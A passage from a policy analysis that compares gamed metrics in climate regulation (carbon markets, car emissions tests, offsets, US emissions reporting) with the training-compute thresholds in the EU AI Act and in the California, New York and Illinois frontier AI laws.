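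Nor is observation enough, as the staged car tests and the forged Chinese coal data showed.

### Who pays the checker

The best evidence on auditors comes from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment on ordinary pollution at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose their own auditors and often paid them less than it would cost to take the readings. The auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were usually higher.

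For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had experts recheck a fifth of their visits. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. In a separate arm, raising government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

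Offset auditors work under the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, summarised in Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), examined 95 Verra projects known to have exaggerated their benefits. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. This can't be read as a failure rate because, as Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) explains, the researchers deliberately chose projects that others had already flagged, and a busy auditor could easily have approved one bad project among many good ones. Still, with so many auditors involved, it is hard to blame a few rogue firms.

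Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that auditing cannot ensure the quality of credits. They attribute this partly to auditors' "unconscious bias" in the client's favour (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, 2025). Fines for fraud would not remove this bias.

Yet plant operators in the EU carbon market choose and pay their verifiers too. According to Carbon Pulse, the European Court of Auditors found that in the market's second phase national authorities did not check these verifiers adequately and made too few visits to plants. The conflict of interest alone therefore can't explain why offsets did so much worse. It probably does most damage when the auditor has room for judgement. A verifier can compare a plant's fuel figure with invoices from a supplier who has no reason to understate the sale, but an offset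 auditor has no comparable record of the trees that loggers would have felled without the project.

Honest checkers also can't make up for a bad formula. Newer forest schemes use independent data providers and a region's average past deforestation instead of a reference area chosen by the developer. Swinfield and colleagues welcome both changes but consider them insufficient. In regions without a scheme, actual deforestation has differed from predictions based on past averages by as much as 100%, and governments may prefer to enrol when they expect deforestation to fall anyway.

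### Distance from the harm, and the chance of repair

Carmakers could improve a car's test results by taping over its seams, without cutting its emissions on the road, because the law relied on laboratory tests. If the metric is a fuel bill, a firm can improve it by burning less fuel, which is what the regulator wants. When the metric is close to the harm, a firm that wants a false result usually has to lie, which carries legal risks that taping doesn't. Cookstove credits fit this pattern, since they are safer from gaming when meters replace surveys.

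Closeness also makes errors easier to see. A regulator who knows that only a fifth of reported cuts are real can demand more cuts or change the test, while one who trusts the reports will stop at T = 10 and consider the policy a success. People discovered the surplus of EU allowances within about a year of the market's start, and drivers' fuel records revealed the gap in car ratings. By contrast, researchers still disagree about which forest projects earned their credits, often after buyers have used those credits.

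Swinfield and colleagues want schemes to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same period. This need not delay payment, because developers already wait for measurements from inside the project. But it would make their income less predictable and show how many credits existing projects should never have received.

| Condition | EU carbon market | Official car figures | Offset credits |
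|---|---|---|---|
| Observed quantity | Yes, mostly from fuel use | Yes, but in a staged test | Only in part; the baseline is an estimate |
| Checkers with no stake | No, plants pay them | No, carmakers paid for the old test | No, developers usually pay them |
| Close to the harm | Yes, except for leakage abroad | Less so; road emissions differ | Varies: closer for waste gases than for surveyed stoves |
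| Passing permits harm | Yes, through spare allowances | Yes, within the fleet average | Yes, the buyer emits more |
| Errors visible and repairable | Yes, though repair took over a decade | Yes, after long delay | Rarely before buyers use the credits |
| Outcome | Emissions about 10–15% lower in 2008–2012 | About 35–40% of the improvement real under the old test | Under 16% of studied credits real |

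Paid checkers and harmful permissions appear in all three columns, so neither can explain the different outcomes. They determine how large an error can grow and how much damage it does. The cases differ in whether the number was observed, how close it was to the harm, and how soon anyone could prove it wrong. These conditions tend to occur together, so three cases aren't enough to separate their effects. Comparisons within a single metric, such as those of the forest projects and the Gujarat plants, provide stronger evidence.

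### Was the EU carbon market gamed at all?

Researchers have found no sign that European plants falsified their yearly emissions on a large scale, though weak checks on verifiers may have let some false reports through. Inflated baselines and generous caps did loosen the limit on emissions, and the imported credits came from a different metric, which had failed.

A lax limit and a gamed metric are easy to confuse because they can produce similar results. In the model, a lax rule with expensive gaming (T = 2, γ = 4) produces 1.6 units of real cuts, and a strict rule with cheap gaming (T = 10, γ = 0.25) produces 2. If firms could trade, the price would also be low in both cases, at 1.6 and 2, because it would equal the cost of the last real unit. If the regulator then demands 10 more units, real cuts rise to 9.6 under the lax rule but only to 4 under the strict one.

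The EU market resembled a weak limit on a sound metric, and its estimated emissions cuts grew as the cap tightened. It is therefore good evidence that such a limit can achieve something and improve later, but poor evidence that a gamed metric can work. Evidence for that has to come from the car limit and the HFC-23 credits, which brought some real cuts despite heavy gaming.

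## Do size thresholds that only trigger reporting change behaviour?

The closest counterpart to a compute threshold in climate policy is a rule that only requires large emitters to report their emissions. Neither puts a value on each unit, as carbon markets, car limits and offset schemes do with each tonne. The best-studied example is the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Since 2010, most facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year have had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains that the same threshold applies to suppliers of fuels and industrial gases, based on the emissions their products could cause.

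Under a rule that only requires reporting, a plant that emits 30,000 tonnes has the same duty as one that emits 3 million, and neither pays for an extra tonne. If such a rule reduces emissions, it must be because plants measure them or because people act on the published figures.

### Emissions at plants that had to report

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility), Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) compared American power plants in the reporting programme with exempt plants. They used difference-in-differences, the method behind many of the EU carbon market studies. They found that plants in the programme cut their emission *rates*, meaning CO2 per unit of electricity, by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies.

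A lower emissions rate does not always mean lower total emissions. If a plant goes from 1,000 to 930 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour but generates 8% more electricity, its total emissions rise slightly. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study, does not make this distinction clear and describes the result as a fall in emissions of more than 7%.

Companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants also shifted some emissions to the exempt ones. According to the NBER summary, emissions at some small exempt plants rose by 25% or more. This leakage was probably modest in tonnes, though. A 25% rise takes an exempt plant from, say, 16,000 tonnes to 20,000. A coal plant that emits 2 million tonnes and cuts its emissions rate by 7% at constant output saves 140,000 tonnes, which would offset the increase at 35 of those small plants.

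The shifting also complicates the estimate, because the plants that received the extra emissions are in the comparison group. If the programme raised their emissions, the difference between the groups overstates how much the reporting plants cut theirs. This is a bigger problem for total emissions than for emission rates, since a plant can generate more electricity without emitting more per megawatt-hour.

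A more serious concern is that large and small power plants differ in other ways. Cheap shale gas was displacing coal in the United States in the same years, and the largest emitters were mostly coal plants. Unless the comparison fully removes that difference, the 7% includes some cuts that reporting did not cause.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, looked beyond power plants to the thousands of industrial facilities in the programme, and found that they cut emissions by 7.9% after the EPA disclosed the data. Facilities started measuring in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the first figures until January 2012. The delay allows a comparison of emissions before publication, when facilities only measured and reported to the regulator, with emissions afterwards. Measurement alone seems not to have reduced emissions.

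That second result is less certain than the first. In an earlier version of the paper, Tomar described the effect of measurement and private reporting as uncertain. Two years is also a short time to replace a boiler or redesign a process, so some of the cuts that followed publication may have begun when managers saw their own plants' figures in 2010.

*Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites several studies that found emissions cuts after mandatory disclosure, including the British study by Downar and colleagues. Britain's rule, adopted in 2013, applies to UK-incorporated companies listed on a stock exchange, so it selects companies by legal status rather than emissions. British firms reduced their emissions by about 8% compared with a control group of European firms, with no significant change in gross margins. Some of the British firms had already been publishing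 their emissions voluntarily, and the rule changed relatively little for them.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found a less encouraging result for the American programme. Affected firms improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) significantly more than unaffected firms, but their absolute emissions did not fall significantly more.

This agrees with the power-plant study, which also found an improvement in rates. It is harder to reconcile with Tomar's 7.9%, but Tomar follows facilities, while Bauckloh and colleagues follow whole firms. If a firm moves production from a reporting facility to an exempt one, the facility's emissions fall but the firm's do not. Growth elsewhere in the firm would have the same effect.

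*Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) describes disclosure laws as an often overlooked alternative to standards, emission taxes and cap-and-trade. The estimated cuts of 7% or 8% from disclosure look similar to those from carbon prices, which Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues put at 4–15% after correcting for publication bias. The disclosure figures are single published estimates without that correction, so they may be too high. There is also better evidence that reporting made plants cleaner per unit of output than that it lowered total emissions.

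### What a cliff edge should do

Economists call a rule whose costs jump at a line a notch. Suppose a plant emits E tonnes, the line is at L, reporting costs F a year and each tonne of cuts costs c. The plant gains by ducking under the line if

c × (E − L) < F

If reporting costs $20,000 a year and cuts cost $20 a tonne, a plant emitting 25,800 tonnes can avoid reporting by cutting just over 800 tonnes, which takes it below the 25,000-tonne threshold. The cut costs about $16,000, so the plant saves about $4,000. A plant emitting 27,000 tonnes would have to spend $40,000 on cuts, so it is better off reporting. The threshold therefore gives a reason to cut only to plants emitting between 25,000 and 26,000 tonnes, because smaller plants are already exempt and larger ones would spend more on cuts than on reporting.

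This kind of avoidance would appear in the data as a cluster of plants just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. The width of that sparse range indicates how much firms would pay to avoid reporting. If reporting cost $1 million instead of $20,000, plants emitting as much as 75,000 tonnes would have a reason to get below the threshold.

A cluster just below the threshold does not show how firms got there, because real cuts would produce the same pattern as false readings like those in the Gujarat audits.

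The American rule gives plants already in the programme little short-term reason to get just under the threshold. They can normally stop reporting only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, or three consecutive years below 15,000.

The EU carbon market also has a size threshold, but plants above it enter a scheme that charges for every tonne they emit. Combustion plants have to join if their capacity exceeds 20 megawatts of heat input. Capacity is harder to adjust than annual emissions, because the firm has to install smaller equipment. Replacing one large boiler with two medium ones isn't enough, since the rule adds together the units on a site. But the rule ignores units below 3 megawatts, so a site with seven 2.9-megawatt boilers could in principle stay outside the scheme despite having a total capacity of 20.3 megawatts.

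Some firms would want to join the market, though, because a plant with more free allowances than it needed could make money that way. In 2023 the EU changed the law so that plants which drop below 20 megawatts by cleaning up their production can choose to stay in the market for some years. Without that option, a firm could lose its free allowances by installing cleaner equipment.

Avoidance at this threshold would also affect the evidence on the market itself, because several of the plant-level studies use slightly smaller plants as their control group. If firms had moved production into those plants, as American power companies did with theirs, the studies would overstate the market's effect.

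### Why plants far above the line would cut

The notch model cannot explain most of the American results. A power plant that emits 2 million tonnes will never get below the 25,000-tonne threshold, and it must report whether or not it cuts emissions by 7%. Yet companies made some of these plants cleaner and moved emissions away from them. The most likely reason is that publication made each tonne matter for a company's reputation, share price or expected regulation. The threshold determined who had to report, and companies then treated the published number as a mild target.

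According to SMU Cox, the business school where Tomar teaches, the study set out to find direct pressure from investors, environmental groups and regulators, but found that facilities were more concerned with how they compared with their peers. A cement manager who sees that a similar kiln emits 15% less per tonne of cement learns that such a cut is possible, and probably affordable. Managers can learn this without anyone outside the industry punishing high emitters, but only if there are public figures for individual plants that are similar enough to compare.

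Tomar finds that concern about future legislation appears to have motivated the comparisons between plants. A plant that pollutes more than its rivals would lose most from a carbon price, so its managers have reason to cut emissions before one is introduced. Bayer and Aklin similarly explain why European firms cut emissions even though allowances were cheap. In both cases, the incentive lasts only while firms expect stricter rules.

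Investors may also put pressure on companies. In the later journal version of their paper, Yang and colleagues treat the stronger response of publicly traded firms as consistent with shareholder pressure. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites a 2014 estimate by Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz that a company's market value is $212 lower for every additional tonne of emissions it discloses. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a permanent cost of about $21 a year for each tonne of annual emissions. But heavy emitters may also be worth less for other reasons, such as old equipment, so disclosure may not explain the whole discount.

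Mining provides better evidence that the audience matters. In a summary of the emissions study for Columbia Law School's blog, Tomar (2023) points to work by Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett on a rule that made American mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but the rule made investors more likely to see them. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% compared with mines whose owners did not have to file financial reports.

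Of the ways reporting might change behaviour, the one with the least support is that managers learn their own numbers and act on them, even if nobody else reads the report. If Tomar is right that measurement alone does little, a duty to report privately to a regulator will change behaviour only if the regulator uses the reports. The same would be true of a compute threshold that triggers confidential filings, because rival developers and investors could not see them.

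The effect of a reporting rule also depends on what it makes public. Companies would like to report lower CO2 emissions, so publishing the figures puts pressure on them to cut. Training compute is different because a developer may be proud of a large training run, and a smaller figure does not show that a model is safe. To get a similar effect, a rule would have to make developers publish a more direct measure of risk, such as safety test results.

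### The American programme in 2026

The EPA now wants to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting programme. According to Utility Dive, the programme stems from a 2008 congressional mandate and has grown to cover 47 categories of facility. About 8,200 large emitters report each year, and the agency has used their data to compile its national emissions inventory (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*).

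In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end mandatory reporting for most categories. A later fact sheet, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), puts the number of these categories at 46. Most of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme, but its duties would be suspended until reporting year 2034. If the proposal became final unchanged, no industry would have to submit data for 2025 (EPA 2025).

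The agency has so far postponed the reports but not abolished them. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that the proposal was still not final on 13 October. A further delay was under discussion in December. Targeted News Service listed a letter from the Petroleum Alliance of Oklahoma supporting an extension, and another industry letter, listed by Struck (2026), gives the extended deadline as 10 March 2027.

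The EPA defended the February delay by saying that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment," Utility Dive reported. This claim conflicts with the studies by Tomar and by Yang and colleagues, even though the programme sets no emission limits. But those studies cover the years after 2010, when firms had more reason to expect federal climate rules. Jones reports that in 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. If fear of legislation drove the earlier cuts, reporting would probably reduce emissions less today, even if every facility kept filing.

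Some firms that must report emissions want to keep the federal reporting system. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes an oil and gas industry that has tried to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system it relies on. Meanwhile, several states are expanding their own requirements. In *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advises that companies may need to stay ready for federal reporting while tracking the state programmes.

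## What do compute thresholds require, and how well do they pick out risky models?

Four laws use a training compute threshold to decide who has extra duties, much as the American reporting programme uses a threshold of 25,000 tonnes of emissions. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26. These thresholds are useful if a model above them is much more likely to be dangerous than one below.

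### The European presumption

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) must document how it built the model, share information with firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

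The EU AI Act applies its safety duties to the upper tier of models, those with "systemic risk". A model is in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this tier must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware against attack.

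A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a second defence, that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. A provider generally cannot avoid the upper tier by adding safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The duties apply while the Commission considers the challenge.

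The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Act has a way to correct each kind of error, but the two corrections are not equally likely to happen. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold has a good reason to start a rebuttal, but the provider of a risky model below it does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission or its panel has to find the model.

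These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act date from late 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three laws cover "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 315's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

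The states also sort developers by revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with a draft federal bill, says the revenue test applies only to "large frontier developers". In Illinois, these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Every developer of frontier models must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and decide when to use them internally. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California,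 and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits start a year later.

Under the state laws, a start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but not a framework. A company with revenue of $10 billion whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under those laws, though the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk.

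### What counts as training compute

The EU counts all the compute used to make a model more capable before release. This includes pre-training (the main training run on a large body of text) and later fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, unless that text is publicly accessible. The compute used to train that other model does not count.

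For example, a developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. If four trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text from another model of the same size, generating them adds 0.8 × 10^24, at about two operations per parameter per token. If fine-tuning adds another 1 × 10^24, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer had published the synthetic text, the compute used to generate it wouldn't count, and the total for the same model would have been 9.4 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold.

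Providers may instead estimate compute from their hardware. For example, if 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10^25, operations.

The Commission treats all versions a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells them under different names. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

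Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argued in 2024 that later training usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. That argument is weaker for newer models. For example, the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), and then merge them into one model.

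Counting the later training also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A technique that adds 1% to the compute count can therefore improve the model far more than a 1% increase in pre-training compute would.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's main argument is that training compute is related to capability through scaling laws. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called its loss, and they find that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. A simple version of the relationship is

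loss = a + b × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, a is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b and k come from experiments. If k is 0.05, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, while doubling compute removes only about 3%. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or rely on them when they fail.

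The formula also shows that the threshold's exact position matters little. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is practically as capable as an otherwise identical one trained with 10.1 × 10^24, but only the second has to meet the EU's safety duties.

Compute's biggest advantage over measures closer to the harm is that developers can estimate it before training. Regulators can learn how a model performs in dangerous-capability tests only once the model exists, and they can count its users only after release. Developers have to budget for compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large run begins.

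People outside the company can check the figure too. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could confirm how much computing a customer used without learning its trade secrets. Verifiers could use the providers' records as they use fuel invoices in the EU carbon market. But a developer that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does, has no outside supplier with such records.

Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these figures suggest that reaching the EU threshold cost very roughly $10 million at the time, which few university groups could pay. But as Heim and Koessler acknowledge,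 the price falls as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers. The revenue tests in the state laws exempt these developers from the heaviest duties even when they cross the threshold.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's guidelines describe training compute as the most suitable measure at present, but an imperfect proxy for capability.

### How many models are above each line?

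Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes used less but might have reached that threshold. The newest models on the list are from about mid-2025, so the number is now higher.

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from what they do reveal. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. According to the notes for its wider database, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a "confident" record may be off by a factor of three and a speculative one by a factor of 30. A regulator with access to the developer's records could determine compute much more accurately, but researchers and journalists can't reliably tell which models the law covers.

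Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and its likely range extends well below 10^26. A more recent summary from Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Another extrapolation from 2025 gives 103 to 306 released models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The two projections are compatible, because steady growth between Epoch's figures would give about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within the second projection's range.

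The counts grow so fast because the compute used for the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading developers go from the EU line of 10^25 to the American line of 10^26 in only about 17 months. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU line within months.

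The EU threshold was still fairly selective in 2025. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission usually treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. The 33 models above the EU threshold were about a tenth of that number.

### How well does compute predict capability?

Epoch roughly tested the link between compute and capability when it filled gaps in its list. Where developers had kept a model's compute secret, Epoch estimated it from the model's benchmark scores, based on models whose compute was known. To check the method, Epoch left out one known model at a time and estimated its compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by as much as a factor of five in some cases.

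Some of those errors are large enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2, another Chinese model, performed like a model with nearly five times its compute.

An average error of a factor of 2.2 is small when models range from 10^23 to more than 10^26 FLOP, and it supports using compute as a rough filter. But the test makes compute look more reliable than it is. Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models would have blurred the relationship. It also excluded reasoning models, which do much of their computation when a user asks a question.

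Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute does not determine capability for today's leading models, because developers can add capability through extra computation at the time of use, or by giving a model tools and memory. This is a good objection to treating compute as a measure of danger, but a threshold used as a filter only requires that models with more compute are usually more capable. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first selection.

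Compute is most reliable as a guide to capability when comparing models from the same developer at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, Pro, and a small one, Flash, built with the same methods. Pro used nearly four times as much training compute and does better on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks. Comparisons across developers and years are much less reliable, because methods improve.

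### Strong models below the line and weak ones above it

Many of the strongest models with published weights use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model's parameters are active for each token. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token, so its training compute is far lower than its total size suggests.

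| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 72 trillion |
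| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 16 trillion |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest case of a strong model below the EU compute threshold. Its pre-training used about a quarter of the threshold, but with enough reasoning time it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests. However, it has less knowledge than larger models and does worse on complex agent tasks, which probably makes it less dangerous than its reasoning scores suggest.

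Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another model far enough below the 10^25 threshold that it would stay under even if later training tripled its total compute. The model's reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 145.05 on an index that combines many benchmarks, in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven months earlier, scored 144.92. These scores are weak evidence that the threshold puts equally capable models on different sides, because Epoch thinks o4-mini was probably below 10^25 too.

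DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developers consider it three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. Its pre-training compute is about 3% short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so whether the EU presumes systemic risk depends on how much compute went into later training and generating private synthetic data. If later training added the 1% that Heim and Koessler considered usual, the model would stay just under the threshold, but the 14% in their largest case would put it over.

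K2-Horizon is probably below the 10^25 threshold, since reaching it in pre-training would take more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' own report, says the model beats one of three closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra, on a test of using software tools and comes close to the other two. Those three were not the most capable closed models available when the report appeared in November 2026.

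Kimi K3 matters more for the American threshold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as very near the frontier when it came out, second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it has 104 billion active parameters. At that size, it would pass the EU threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Kimi K2 used, so the EU rules probably cover it. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in pre-training, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. The state laws therefore don't cover this near-frontier model unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of compute on later training.

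Some weak models are also above the EU threshold. Epoch's list includes Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B, all from 2023 or 2024, which were trained with 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Whether these cases are errors depends on which models the threshold is meant to cover. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so GPT-4 no longer belongs in the upper tier, and a model six months behind the leaders may not either. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, a model that was dangerous in 2025 is still dangerous in 2026, even if better models exist. Developers can also match that model with less compute every year.

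### What a crude filter is worth

Nobody has a list of which models are dangerous, so nobody can calculate the error rate of the real thresholds. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. It would miss 2 dangerous models and flag 22 that are not dangerous.

The threshold catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models, or 80%. Only 8 of the 30 models it flags are dangerous, or 27%, so most companies that face extra duties face them for models that aren't dangerous. Still, regulators who picked 30 models at random would find only 1.5 dangerous ones on average.

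Now suppose that 3 of the 8 slip under the line, whether by design or because their developers found cheaper methods.

| Selection | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of examined models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Random picks | 30 | 1.5 | 15% | 5% |
| Threshold after 3 slip under | 27 | 5 | 50% | 19% |
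| Random picks | 27 | 1.35 | 13.5% | 5% |

Regulators would have to examine 5.4 models for every dangerous one they found, up from 3.75 before the three slipped under the threshold. If they chose models at random, they would have to examine 20. In this example, the threshold does worse than chance only if at least 7 of the 8 dangerous models escape it.

However, random selection is easy to beat. Regulators could instead examine the 30 models with the best benchmark scores, which would catch efficient models like DeepSeek-V4-Flash and leave out GPT-4. Compute's main advantage over benchmark scores is that regulators can know it before a model exists, so they have less reason to rely on it once a model has been released.

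The example also assumes that all dangerous models are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one of the three that slipped under the threshold accounts for half of the total risk, and the other nine dangerous models share the rest equally. The threshold still catches five of the ten dangerous models, but those five account for only 28% of the risk, about twice what the random picks would cover on average.

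## Have developers gamed compute thresholds?

No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a legal compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it, or to have given a regulator a false compute figure. No provider appears to have publicly challenged the EU's presumption of systemic risk either. The few cases that look suspicious each have a more likely explanation.

### Strong models under the line

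On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some took much less, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply pointed out that the largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

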